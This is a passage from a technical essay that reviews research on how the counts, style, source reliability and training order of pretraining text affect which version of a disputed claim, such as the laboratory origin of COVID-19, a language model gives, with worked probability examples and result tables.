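which is lowest where 0.25/q = 0.75/(1 − q), so at q = 0.25. With natural logarithms the loss there is 0.56. An even-handed q of 0.5 would raise it to 0.69, so training pushes the model away from an even split.

If the date is visible, the best predictions are 10 per cent for early documents and 70 per cent for late ones, and the average loss falls to 0.40. Training therefore rewards a model for picking up signs of when a text was written. Most signs only partly reveal the date. Suppose 80 per cent of the late documents and 20 per cent of the early ones mention vaccination, whichever side they take. The best prediction is then 44 per cent for a document that mentions vaccination and 15 per cent for one that doesn't.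 If a user just asks whether the claim is plausible, the question gives no such sign, and a model that matches frequencies predicts 25 per cent again.

If each late document counted as much as w early ones, the undated prediction would be (90 + 210w)/(900 + 300w), which reaches one half at w = 6. Extra copies of old pages raise the bar. With two copies of every early document, the prediction drops to 19 per cent and the late documents need a weight of 12. (Whether text that a model sees late in training gets extra weight is a separate question.)

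With a probability of 25 per cent, the model will call the claim plausible in about a quarter of its answers only if the software running it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. If the software always picks the most probable token, the model will call the claim baseless every time. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) describes the same two outcomes for contradictory training text, where a model may give several answers at random or only the most frequent one.

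The 25 per cent figure is also not an estimate of what people believed, because the table omits anyone who found the claim plausible during the stigma period but kept quiet about it.

### How closely trained models follow the counts

Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) ran the closest experiment to this example with real text in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*. They trained two copies of T5, a Google model that fills in blanks, on the same news articles from 2010 to 2018. For one copy, they put the year in front of each passage. They tested both on sentences such as "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___", where the answer was Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019. On a scale from 0 to 100 for overlap with the correct answer, the dated copy scored 29.6 and the undated one 28.1. When only the dated copy was right, the undated one had often given whichever team or person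 was more prominent over the whole period.

This is the averaging expected from the example, though the gap is small, perhaps because neither copy could answer most of the questions. The questions also concern changes in the world, such as Ronaldo's move to Juventus. Nobody was penalised for reporting that move, so the articles from each year are a fair record of what their writers knew.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training data of three open model families and used a language model to label documents as supporting or opposing eight broad policies, such as restricting migration or expanding social welfare. They then asked the models whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, collecting 2,160 answers to each statement across different wordings. The balance of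 opinion in the data correlated at 0.88 with the balance in the models' answers, and most of the models already showed this pattern before post-training.

Frequency matching would produce this correlation, but the correlation doesn't prove that it happened. The corpora had very similar balances on the eight policies, so the correlation may mostly reflect that some policies are more popular than others in all of them. It can't show that a different corpus would have produced a different model. Some political opinions carry a stigma in some circles, but Ceron and colleagues didn't separate those out or sort the documents by date.

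To establish cause and effect, researchers have to control how often each claim appears in the training text. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) invented 50 pairs of people who shared several facts, and continued training three existing models on text about them. They used five levels of imbalance in how often one shared fact appeared with each person. In all three models, a greater imbalance shifted later answers towards the person who had appeared with that fact more often. But the effect was about ten times as strong in Ministral-3 as in Llama-3.2, with Qwen2.5 in between. The researchers updated only the last four blocks of layers in each model, so the size of the effect might be different in pretraining.

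*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a strong link between how often a fact occurs in a corpus and whether a model can recall it. But *LMEnt* (2025) reports that models forget some facts that appear more than a thousand times in training and learn some that appear ten times or fewer. So for any single claim, even a perfect count of the documents on each side would give only a rough forecast of the model's answer.

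### Formal prose counts for more

Documents also differ in how much a model learns from each. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each two contradictory sets of facts: birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. They wrote up each set five times, using one style for the first set and a different style for the second, and trained LLaMA-2-7B, an open model, on these texts. Their score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model gave the higher probability to the facts from the first style, so 50 means that style made no difference.

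Facts in newspaper style scored 60.7 against social-media style and 63.9 against the style of a novel. Newspaper and scientific styles were level, at 50.3. Correct spelling scored 59.5 against poor spelling. The model still preferred the newspaper facts when the test sentences read like a novel, so it wasn't just matching the style of the test. Li and colleagues repeated the newspaper and social-media comparison on four models. Pythia-6.9B had the strongest preference for newspaper style, at 77.3, and deepseek-llm-7B, a Chinese model, had the weakest, at 57.2. Larger Pythia models preferred newspaper style more than smaller ones did.

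Li and colleagues suspected that models favour formal text because it usually agrees with the rest of the training data. They tested this with made-up newspaper names, which had no existing reputation. For one group of invented people, they added neutral biographies that supported the facts from one set of newspapers more often than those from the other. Each person in a second group had one biography from each set and no neutral ones. When both sets had equal support in the first group, the model showed almost no preference between them in the second. When the support was nine to one, the model clearly favoured the better-supported newspapers in the second group.

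They repeated this with a single invented publication, *Global News*, with volume numbers below 1,000 on one side and above 1,000 on the other. The model picked up that difference too. Volume numbers roughly track dates, so a model can apparently learn to rely on text from one period more than another. It favours the period that agrees with most of the other text. If most of a corpus's text on a subject is old, the model could therefore treat old documents as more reliable than new ones.

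The preference for newspaper-style text wasn't fixed, either. It disappeared when newspaper-style and novel-style text had equal support, and it reversed when the novel-style text had nine times as much. All of these experiments took already trained models and trained them further on invented biographies. Nobody has shown that the preference arises this way in pretraining, though it would be odd if it came from anywhere else.

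Early dismissals of a laboratory origin for COVID-19 appeared in journals and newspapers, while much of the argument for a laboratory accident appeared in blogs and on social media. If Li and colleagues' result about style carries over, a model learned more from each dismissal than from each post arguing for an accident. The difference should be smaller for airborne transmission, because the aerosol researchers who disagreed with WHO argued in journals.

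*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) studies how models choose between different kinds of sources in a prompt. This is a separate question from which version training favours, because the model isn't being trained when it reads a prompt.

### Learning which sources are reliable

A model might also learn which sources help it predict other text, and then take in more from them. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two stages, mainly on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights.

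In the first stage, the researchers gave famous people random aliases. They trained the model on definitions, such as one stating that "xyz" stood for Cleopatra, and on questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were meaningless strings of six letters. Definitions with the first tag always matched the questions and answers, and definitions with the second tag never did. In the second stage, they trained the model only on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. All of these definitions were true.

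Afterwards the model answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text. They describe the effect as small but significant. It became noticeable in models with about a billion weights and grew with model size. But in a test that asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a brand-new tag than with the reliable one, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

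In the most relevant variation, the first tag appeared with true definitions 95 per cent of the time, and the second with false definitions 95 per cent of the time. The model learned more from the false definitions with the first tag than from the true definitions with the second, even though questions and answers in the same training data contradicted the false definitions.

WHO's "NOT airborne" post would be an example. A health agency's pages agree with other text on thousands of subjects, from the symptoms of measles to the dosage of common drugs, so a model that has learned to rely on them would accept this mistaken claim too. It would treat a correct dismissal the same way, because its reliance depends on the source's general record, which may have little to do with how good the source's evidence was on a particular day.

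Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that they used only toy datasets, and real sources lack clean tags. A web page may include its publisher's name, only a recognizable house style, or neither if the developer's software has removed the menus and headers. No one knows how much of this effect remains in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

### One consistent error or many different ones

Some researchers have hoped that training would favour true answers even when false ones are equally common, because a model has limited room to store what it learns. One short rule gives the correct answers to a thousand sums, but the model would have to memorize a thousand random mistakes one at a time. The true answers take less space, so a model that compresses its training text would favour them.

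Krestnikov (2026) tried to demonstrate this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* but later withdrew most of the claim. He trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, and in the other they followed a single false rule, such as always expanding a(b + c) to ab + c.

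Researchers usually score such a model by checking whether it gives the correct solution a higher probability than one particular wrong one. This test is misleading when many different errors are possible. Suppose a model gives 50 per cent to the correct answer and spreads the other 50 per cent evenly over ten possible errors. The correct answer is then ten times as probable as each error, although the model has only matched the frequencies in its training data. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of every error his software could have produced and compared the total with the probability of the correct answer.

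By this measure, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 59.0 per cent of the probability when the errors were random. A model that only matched frequencies would give it 50 per cent. The usual test gave 87.4 per cent. Smaller models showed no preference for the truth on the same text. When the wrong solutions followed a single false rule, the correct solution got between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent, falling short of 50 mostly because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. Results were similar for models with up to three billion weights, where the correct solution got about 55 to 57 per cent against random errors and about 50 per cent against a consistent rule.

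Krestnikov's compression explanation failed when he tested it. Making a false rule longer, and so harder to compress, did not raise the correct answer's share. That share seemed to depend more on whether the model could predict the error from the problem. When one visible digit determined which error appeared, the share fell to about 43 to 45 per cent, though the drop may partly reflect the model's lower confidence in its arithmetic.

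When the errors were consistent, the model favoured the more common version. It assigned the false solution a higher probability in 72 per cent of pairs when 60 per cent of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90 per cent of pairs when 80 per cent did. The result was similar when names were changed throughout Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of both versions did not favour the original.

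Stigma tends to produce consistent text, because journalists copy one another's phrases and "debunked conspiracy theory" becomes the standard description. Krestnikov's experiments give no reason to think that training would filter out such a dismissal if it were mistaken, or a mistaken theory whose supporters all told the same story. The comparison is loose, because his false rules produced errors on thousands of separate problems, while a disputed claim about a pandemic is one question with no rule behind it. He leaves open what happens when whole bodies of real-world belief compete.

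His point about scoring applies more directly. Early supporters of a laboratory origin were split between an accident with a natural virus, an engineered virus and a weapon. Suppose a model assigned a 50 per cent probability to a natural origin and split the other 50 per cent evenly between those three. If it always chose the most probable answer, it would give a natural origin every time someone asked how the pandemic began. Asking whether a laboratory was involved at all might produce a different result. Natural origin also has variants, involving different animals and places, so the wording of a question could favour either origin.

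### Two answers in one model

The model still retains the version that loses. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had two biographies that contradicted each other on one fact. They trained a second copy without the contradictions, then checked what each copy would have predicted at every layer. Confidence rose steadily in both copies until layer 40. After that, it kept rising in the second copy but fell in the first, as probability moved to the rival answer. Three other models showed the same pattern.

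Pham and colleagues could sometimes flip the answer by replacing the activity of a single layer with that of the second copy. In one layer of GPT-2 XL, this worked for about 21 per cent of the invented conflicts and about 9 per cent of conflicts about real people and events. Real conflicts therefore seem to be stored less neatly than invented ones, which is a reason to be cautious about every experiment with invented biographies.

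In *DYNAMICQA*, Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same thing by questioning models. They collected 2,500 questions whose answers had never changed on Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, and 2,495 whose answers had changed. Another 694 came from controversial Wikipedia articles in which editors had undone one another's changes. They put each question to three models, each with about seven billion weights, first alone and then with a passage that gave an answer, sometimes one they had substituted for the original.

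| Model | Unchanged facts | Changed facts | Disputed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 78% | 61% | 64% |
| Mistral | 71% | 52% | 63% |
| Qwen2 | 61% | 45% | 60% |

The table gives the share of cases in which the model adopted the passage's answer. The passages worked best on facts with only one version, although one might expect a model that has seen several versions to change its answer more easily. Among the changed facts, the number of Wikidata edits was one of the better predictors of resistance, predicting it better than the subject's popularity did, but all the predictors together explained only about 14 per cent of the variation for Llama-2.

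Marjanović and colleagues also sampled ten answers to each question and measured how much they differed in meaning. Among the changed facts, this variation had almost no relation to how far a passage shifted Llama-2's answers. Consistent answers therefore don't show that a model has learned only one answer. The disputed facts are the closest any of these experiments come to claims like the laboratory origin, but most are small details that editors argued over, and a fact can be disputed without anyone being afraid to state it.

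Current models still tend to give only one version. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about which reliable sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. The best model, Kimi K3, gave both answers 52 per cent of the time and only one 45 per cent of the time. The models had probably learned some of the answers they left out, since letting GPT-5.6 Sol reason before answering raised its share of complete answers by 14 percentage points.

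The researchers also counted how many documents in an open web corpus supported each answer. Models were more likely to know at least one answer when more documents supported the more common one, and more likely to give both when more documents supported the rarer one. This is only a correlation, and the corpus is a stand-in for training data that companies don't publish. But if it holds for stigmatized claims, a period of stigma does its damage mainly by reducing how many documents people write in defense of a view, and doubling the number of dismissals would hide the view less than halving the number of pages that defend it.

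### When several cues favour the older view

In the laboratory-origin case, most of these effects favour text from 2020. The dismissals were more numerous and more formal, agreed with one another, and came from publishers whose other pages are usually right. It is reasonable to infer that the early view influences models more than its number of documents would suggest. This is still an inference, because each study varied only one or two of these factors at a time, and none used a claim that people had been afraid to voice.

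In the example with 1,200 documents, suppose that formal style and a reliable publisher together make a document count three times, a figure chosen only for illustration. If everyone who calls the claim baseless writes formally for reliable publishers, and everyone who calls it plausible writes on informal sites in both periods, the undated prediction falls from 25 to 10 per cent. If the supporters move into newspapers and journals once the stigma lifts, it falls only to 21 per cent. The second assumption fits the laboratory-origin claim better, given the 2021 letter in *Science* and the White House's later support. Style and source would then mostly reduce the influence of the few early defenders, and would matter less than the number of early dismissals.

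The cues may also overlap. If a model treats formal style only as a sign of a reliable publisher, a document with both features has little more influence than a document with only one. Researchers could test this with invented claims, keeping the numbers of early and late documents fixed while independently varying three things: style, the publisher's record on other subjects, and whether supporters give the same account or different ones. Training a separate model on each of the eight combinations would show whether the effects add together.

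A second experiment could use real text. Researchers would collect documents from 2020 about the laboratory origin, rewrite the dismissals as forum posts and the forum posts as newspaper articles, and leave the arguments and numbers unchanged. They would then continue training one copy of a model on the originals and another on the rewrites. If the second copy gave the laboratory origin a clearly higher probability, style would be part of the explanation. People would have to check the rewrites by hand, since a language model asked to turn an angry post into a news report may well tone down the claim.

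## Does later text count for more?

Recency of writing is how late someone wrote a document, and recency of exposure is how late in the training run the model saw it. These can differ, since a model may see an article from April 2020 in the last hour of its training and one from 2025 in the first. Developers choose the order in which a model sees documents. Showing it the newest ones last might give them the extra weight that the 300 late documents in the earlier example needed to compete with the 900 early ones.

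### Shuffled text and ordered text

Most developers feed the pooled crawls to the model in random order, which does not favour later writing. A page from 2020 is as likely to come near the end of training as a page from 2025.

In practice, models trained on shuffled text are often more accurate about older years. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) trained two models with six billion weights each on 2.5 trillion tokens of web text. They trained one on crawls from 2020 to 2024 in shuffled order, and the other on crawls from 2018 to 2025 in date order, with about 315 billion tokens from each year. They then tested both on about 7,000 facts that change over time, such as who coached the Charlotte Hornets basketball team in a given year. Each question had four answer choices, so guessing would be right about a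 quarter of the time. The wrong choices included people who had held the job in neighbouring years.

The shuffled model did best on 2015 and 2020 and was close to guessing on 2024, although its training text ran into that year. Fabre and colleagues suspect that older facts prevailed because they are repeated in crawl after crawl. The ordered model did best on recent years, with 38.6 per cent correct for 2024 and 34.1 per cent for 2018. The scores of four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen3) declined towards 2024, as the shuffled model's did. Larger models in a family scored higher overall, but their scores showed the same decline.

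The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the ordered model also read crawls from 2025, whose pages describe 2024 with hindsight, and the shuffled model didn't. But Fabre and colleagues saved a copy of the ordered model after each year of crawls, and these copies consistently did best on the year just before their own data ended, so the extra crawls can't be the whole explanation. Training in date order also didn't make up for thin coverage. When the final model had to write out its answers about 2024, it scored about 0.4 out of 1 on the most popular tenth of subjects and between 0.10 and 0.15 on the less popular half. If few people took up a once-stigmatized claim after the penalty for making it ended, the claim would probably gain little from appearing last in training.

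### Changing facts in an invented world

On the web, newer and older text differ in much more than date. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, removed those differences by using invented data. For their smallest model, they invented 25,000 people and wrote 1,000 short records about each, dated from 2000 to 2024. Every record gives six facts. Birthday and birthplace never change, university and field of study change about three times, and employer and employer's city change about ten times.

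They arranged the records in two ways, by date and at random. They made three versions of each arrangement, one with the year at the start of every record, one with no years, and one with the year on a random half of the records. They trained models with 110, 350 and 682 million weights on each of the six corpora, for five passes through the data.

When the 110-million-parameter model was trained on dated records in chronological order, it did well on the years it had just been trained on and badly on the rest. In every pass from 2000 to 2024, its performance on 2005 rose and then collapsed. When the dated records were shuffled, the model did well on all the years tested, even during the first pass. Zhao and Zhu call the first kind of model a specialist and the second a generalist.

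They explain the difference by asking how much a date helps a model predict a fact. Let *I* be the fact in question (say, one woman's employer), *V* its value and *Y* the year. Within any stretch of consecutive records, the benefit of knowing the year is

H(*V* | *I*) − H(*V* | *I*, *Y*),

where H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits, for the best possible predictor. The first term is the uncertainty about the employer when the predictor knows only whose employer it is, and the second is the uncertainty when it also knows the year. The difference is the mutual information between value and year, given the fact.

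Suppose a stretch of text contains four records about the woman's employer, two from 2005 that name a bank and two from 2020 that name a hospital. A predictor that ignores the year can at best give each employer a probability of one half, for a loss of one bit per record. A predictor that uses the year can give the correct employer a probability of one, which reduces the loss to zero. If the records come in date order instead, all four in the stretch might be from 2005 and name the bank. A predictor can then give the bank a probability of one without using the year, so using the year doesn't reduce the loss.

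In Zhao and Zhu's ordered corpus, two consecutive records about the same person had the same values 99 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent after shuffling. The year provided at most 0.01 bits of information per record in an ordered stretch and 0.69 bits in a shuffled one. A model trained on ordered text therefore gains almost nothing in prediction from learning what dates mean. Zhao and Zhu confirmed this by copying each model's internal activity on a question about 2024 into its processing of the same question about an earlier year. The year affected the shuffled model's answer strongly and early, but the ordered model's answer weakly and gradually.

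The same formula applies to opinions. If the 900 early and 300 late documents from the earlier example are shuffled together, the date provides about 0.24 bits of information per document about the opinion expressed. If the documents are in date order, it provides no additional information, except in a stretch that contains documents from both periods.

### Questions that don't name a year

A model that knows which value belongs to which year may still not give the latest one when the question has no date. Zhao and Zhu tested this on a 110-million-parameter model trained on shuffled records, half of them dated. On undated questions, it gave the latest value only 25 per cent of the time. The people in the data typically had about four universities and eleven employers each, so a model that picked among these without regard to time would also be right only occasionally.

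They then trained this model a little further on records it had already seen. For each person, they used 100 dated records in random order and 200 undated ones in date order. Accuracy on undated questions rose to 93 per cent, while accuracy on dated questions stayed at 98. When they shuffled the same 300 records, accuracy on undated questions was 22 per cent. The dates of writing were the same in both runs, so the difference must come from how recently the model had seen each record.

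This is strong evidence that training order can decide which of several answers a model gives, at least in small models and an invented world. How far the result applies to a stigmatized claim depends on what one wants from the model. Each of Zhao and Zhu's records was correct for its year, and none was missing because someone was afraid to write it, so the latest value was always the right answer to an undated question. For the laboratory-origin claim, training in date order would favour whatever people were saying at the end of the data, which would have been a dismissal of the claim if the data had ended in the spring of 2020.

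### How easily a model changes its answer

Zhao and Zhu also measured how quickly each model could learn something new. They took one fact, such as a person's employer in 2024, and trained a small set of added weights on a sentence giving a different employer. They counted the training steps until the new answer became more probable than the old one.

| Model size (weights) | No dates: ordered / shuffled | Half dated: ordered / shuffled | All dated: ordered / shuffled |
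|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million | 51 / 88 | 53 / 75 | 53 / 73 |
| 350 million | 50 / 116 | 50.5 / 94 | 55 / 90 |
| 682 million | 49 / 118 | 50 / 100 | 54 / 87.5 |

The median number of steps was 27 to 58 per cent lower for ordered models. The reduction was similar when the new fact concerned a person the model had never read about.

A simple formula predicts most of this:

number of steps ≈ *D* / (η × *A* × ‖*g*₀‖₁).

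*D* is the initial gap between the old and new answers, measured in log-probability. The learning rate η sets the size of each adjustment, *A* is a constant that Zhao and Zhu fitted once, and ‖*g*₀‖₁ is the total size of the gradient at the first step, or how strongly the weights respond to the new sentence. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the number of steps Zhao and Zhu counted. Both kinds of model often started with similar gaps, but the ordered models closed them about two and a half times as fast on average.

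Without dates, larger shuffled models needed more steps, rising from 88 to 118, while the ordered ones stayed at about 50. Nobody has shown that this trend continues in models thousands of times larger, but if it did, it would be hard to change a view that a shuffled model had learned from years of text with only a few late articles. A model that updates quickly would also pick up mistakes quickly. In February 2020 it would have learned to call the laboratory hypothesis debunked as easily as it learned to call it plausible in May 2021.

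### A trace of when the model learned something

Models may also store information about when they learned something. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) gave random aliases to 16,000 famous people and divided the people into six groups. They trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on questions and answers about each group in turn. Then they asked the model about the aliases and recorded its activations, the numbers passed between its layers.

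The average activations for the six groups lay along a line in the order of training. A probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, could distinguish first-group aliases from sixth-group aliases with about 90 per cent accuracy, including aliases it had not been trained on. After some extra training, in about 80 per cent of cases, the model could correctly name the training stage in which an alias had appeared. When the researchers trained the model on an earlier group again, that group moved to the "most recent" end of the line.

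The trace persisted after 30 more passes through all six groups mixed together, with the probe still right about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. When the researchers mixed the groups from the start, the probe did no better than chance. Fully shuffled pretraining should therefore leave no such trace separating 2020 documents from 2025 ones, but one could appear if a developer trained on a batch of newer text afterwards.

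None of this shows that a model treats what it learned later as more reliable. Each alias belonged to only one group, so the training data never included both an early and a late statement about the same person. A group's position on the line also reflected the amount of training, since 15 passes instead of five moved it further towards the recent end. To test whether models treat later claims as more reliable, researchers could give each alias one birthplace in the first stage and another in the sixth, then shift the activations along the line and see whether the answer changed. Zhao and Zhu's ordered models did give later answers, but later training may simply have overwritten the earlier ones.

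### What developers put last

Many developers end pretraining with a smaller, selected mix of text, so the data isn't shuffled uniformly from start to finish. They also usually lower the learning rate towards the end, as Fabre and colleagues did, from 0.001 to 0.0001 over the last 30,000 steps. Each late document then changes the weights less than it would have earlier, though there is also less training left to undo the change.

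Developers of open models say they choose this late text by subject and quality. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) report in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* that the makers of OLMo 3 selected mathematics, science, code and examples of following instructions, while the makers of Qwen3 added more science, engineering and reasoning. Thomas and colleagues also note that developers generally tune their mixtures without directly considering the age of the text. The selected text could still happen to be newer than the rest, but van Adrichem and colleagues' counts of the years mentioned in OLMo 2's text give only weak evidence of this.

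The data mix used late in training can also affect how a model handles a disputed claim because of who wrote the text. If the mix contains many scientific papers, it may push the model towards an animal origin for COVID-19, because most of the virologists who write such papers favour one. This would look like an effect of date only if the papers were also recent.

Some evidence suggests that the last stages of training matter most for facts that depend on the period the text comes from. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) used models that differed only in the year of their web text to find test questions whose answers were sensitive to that year. Among equally difficult knowledge questions, those with more year-dependent answers tended to show a larger increase late in training in a model's preference for the correct answer. The tests have settled answers, so how the two sides of a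 disputed claim develop during training remains unknown.

### Continuing to train on newer crawls

A developer can update an old model by training it further on newer text instead of starting again. This is called continued pretraining, and it is the clearest case in which newer text also comes later in training.

For their benchmark TiC-LM, Li and colleagues trained models with up to three billion weights on 114 monthly crawls, one after another. Models trained each month on only the newest crawl became clearly worse at predicting the older ones. The standard remedy is replay, which mixes in older text. The researchers trained a single model with half of each month's text from the new crawl and half from earlier ones, and lowered the learning rate over the years. It roughly matched a series of models retrained from scratch every two years, with 2.6 times less computation.

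Replay also changes how much text each period contributes in total. Under that half-and-half rule, all earlier months share the replayed half equally, and early months are replayed many more times than late ones. The newest crawl comes last in training, but over the whole run the second month supplies about five times as much text.

*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports that even 10 per cent of replayed text preserves much of a model's earlier knowledge. Its analysis finds that replay moves the point at which training settles closer to the old knowledge, which helps when that knowledge is still correct. In TiC-LM, replay improved results on mathematics questions and on the documentation of NumPy, a long-established library, but worsened them on general programming questions and on PyTorch, a newer library that changes quickly. Developers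 can find the best amount of replay for software by checking against the current documentation, but they have no such check for the origin of the pandemic, where the older majority view may or may not be the better one.

Fabre and colleagues found the same trade-off. When they ended training on an even mix of 2025 text and selected 2020 text, the ordered model's choices improved slightly on older facts and worsened on facts from 2021 to 2025. Averaging the weights of the copies saved after each year did not help. An equal average of all eight scored 29.7 per cent on 2018 and 23.7 per cent on 2025, lower than the final model on both.

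Newer crawls contain many old pages, so training on them involves some replay even if the developer doesn't want it. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) continued training six models on data collected after their cutoffs, and five of them also improved on questions about the time before the cutoff. The paper notes that newer crawls inevitably overlap with the original training data. If a claim went through a stigma period, a crawl from 2025 can include dismissals from 2020 that are still online, and the model is then trained on them again. In *Fresh in Memory*, training on old material again was enough to move it to the most recent position.

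### Keeping only recent text

A more drastic option is to leave out the older crawls. Thomas and colleagues tested this on FineWeb, a large corpus of filtered web pages. For each of a series of cutoff years, they trained one model on everything up to the cutoff and another on only the five years before it. They repeated this with five training recipes and measured how well each model predicted text from the year after its cutoff.

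The recent-window models usually did better on web pages and on PubMed, a database of medical papers. On arXiv, a site for physics, mathematics and computer science papers, neither policy had a clear advantage. Further training on papers from a single year gave similar results. The most recent year was always the best choice for PubMed, but for arXiv it was best in only 12 of 18 cases. Thomas and colleagues suggest including less old text the older it gets, rather than discarding it, and testing the mix on recent text from the subject that matters.

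Their measure gives a model a higher score for predicting next year's text well, whether or not that text is accurate. A model trained on the last five years would predict the White House's 2025 page on the laboratory origin of COVID-19 better than one trained mostly on 2020, but that wouldn't make the page's claims any better supported. Limiting the training data to recent years also removes less old text than it seems to, because FineWeb dates pages by when they were crawled, and a 2020 article that stayed online can appear in later crawls too.

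Training only on recent crawls could do real harm where a claim has become less respectable but no less well supported. The best arguments for it may all date from before the change, and dropping the early crawls would remove any that are no longer online.

### Putting dates on documents

Developers could tell the model when each document was written instead of favouring one period. Dhingra and colleagues found a small gain from this in an experiment with news articles, and Li and colleagues list adding dates to training documents as a promising next step for TiC-LM.

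Zhao and Zhu's results suggest that dates work best combined with chronological order. In one corpus, they shuffled the records from before 2021 and kept their dates, then put the records from 2021 onwards in date order and removed half of the dates. Of the ways they tried to arrange the biographies from scratch, only this one produced a model that answered well about past years and, when the question named no year, about the present. They found the same with invented software tools whose settings change between versions. When the question named no version, the model trained this way gave the latest setting 98 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for one trained on the same records fully shuffled.

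They also tried it on a real model, Google's Gemma-2-9B, using facts from Fabre and colleagues' questions. A short period of further training raised the model's accuracy on undated questions about the present from 42 to 98 per cent, and on questions about past years from 40 to 99 per cent. But on similar facts left out of this training, the model got wrong about a quarter of the past-year questions it had previously answered correctly. Using this method to update a model on the pandemic could make its answers about the history of another dispute less accurate.

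Storing dates in a model's weights can also fail outright. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *Engram Injection*, trained small sets of added weights to hold facts that change, such as a user's preferred city, and gave the model the current time as a set of numbers. At times seen in training, the model usually gave the currently correct answer a higher probability than the outdated one. The researchers then asked about 62 changed facts at times before and after each change, using an interval excluded from training. The model didn't get both answers right for any of them. When the full dated history was in the prompt instead, the same underlying model got 59 of the 62 right. The model with added weights had apparently learned particular times without learning the rule that connects them. Numbers from a clock are very different from years written in ordinary text, so this is weak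 evidence about dated web pages, but it is a reason to test dates that the training didn't cover.

*TiMoE* trains a separate part of the model, called an expert, on each period's text. When a question comes with a date, it combines only the experts whose text is no later than that date. Developers can add an expert for a new period without changing the old ones, so later text doesn't overwrite what the model learned from earlier text. If a question has no date, someone still has to choose one.

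All these methods depend on knowing when people wrote the documents, and most web pages don't record that reliably. Even with perfect dates, the training data would show only what people published while a claim was stigmatized, not how many others privately agreed with it.

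## What do models answer when the accepted view has changed?

A model that has learned several versions of a fact often gives an old one when a question doesn't specify a year. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, measured this with 20,148 questions built from Wikipedia tables that have a column of dates. Each question had at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. They asked Meta's Llama 2 the questions without naming a year and compared its answers with the correct ones for every year. Llama 2's training data ended in September 2022, but its answers most closely matched the correct ones for 2019.

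The largest version of Llama 2 scored 17.2 out of 100 for overlap with the 2022 answers. When an answer from any year counted as correct, it scored 55.9. Further training on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers, with no dates in the text, raised the 2022 score to 27.9 on new questions from other Wikipedia pages. The any-year score stayed almost the same, at 55.4, so the training mostly changed which year's answer the model gave. Training on answers from randomly chosen years had no such effect. Adding "as of year 2022, the answer is" to the question, along with five worked examples, raised the 2022 score to 27.4 without any extra training.

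The same method could also move the model's answers to an earlier year. Training it on answers from 2010 raised its score for that year to 2.8 times what it had been. Training on Natural Questions, a popular set of training questions, moved its answers towards 2017, probably because much of the information in the set dates from around then. A developer could therefore shift a model's answers to an earlier year by accident. General training in following instructions didn't improve the score for 2022. Tülu 2, a version of Llama 2 trained this way, scored 16.2 for that year, slightly below the original.

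Like the older Llama 2, the OLMo 2 models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested in 2026 gave outdated answers about recurring events. All of these questions concern changes in the world, and every answer was right in its own year. If a claim's acceptability has reversed, training a model to answer as of 2022 could give it that year's prevailing opinion, whether or not the evidence supported it. Nobody has checked whether training a model on the sports results or office-holders of 2022 also shifts its opinions to those of that year.

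### Medical reviews whose verdict changed

Medicine has many documented cases in which new evidence changed the accepted answer. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) uses reviews by Cochrane, an international organization that gathers and assesses the trials on a medical question. Cochrane updates many of its reviews as new trials appear. Of 1,535 questions it had reviewed more than once, the verdict had changed for 512, and these became a test called MedChangeQA. In 2011, for example, reviewers couldn't say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. In 2019 they concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, though perhaps only slightly.

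Eight models answered each question with "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The questions did not mention a year, and the models had no documents to consult. Vladika and colleagues compared the answers with the newest verdict and with the most recent earlier verdict that differed from it.

| Model | Answers matching the outdated verdict | F1, outdated verdicts | F1, newest verdicts |
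|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.6% | 33.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 34.1 | 31.1 |
| Mistral 24B | 38.7% | 33.9 | 33.7 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 37.3% | 35.9 | 33.1 |
| BioMistral 7B | 37.1% | 36.3 | 35.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35.4% | 30.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.2% | 26.7 | 34.1 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 32.0% | 29.3 | 33.2 |

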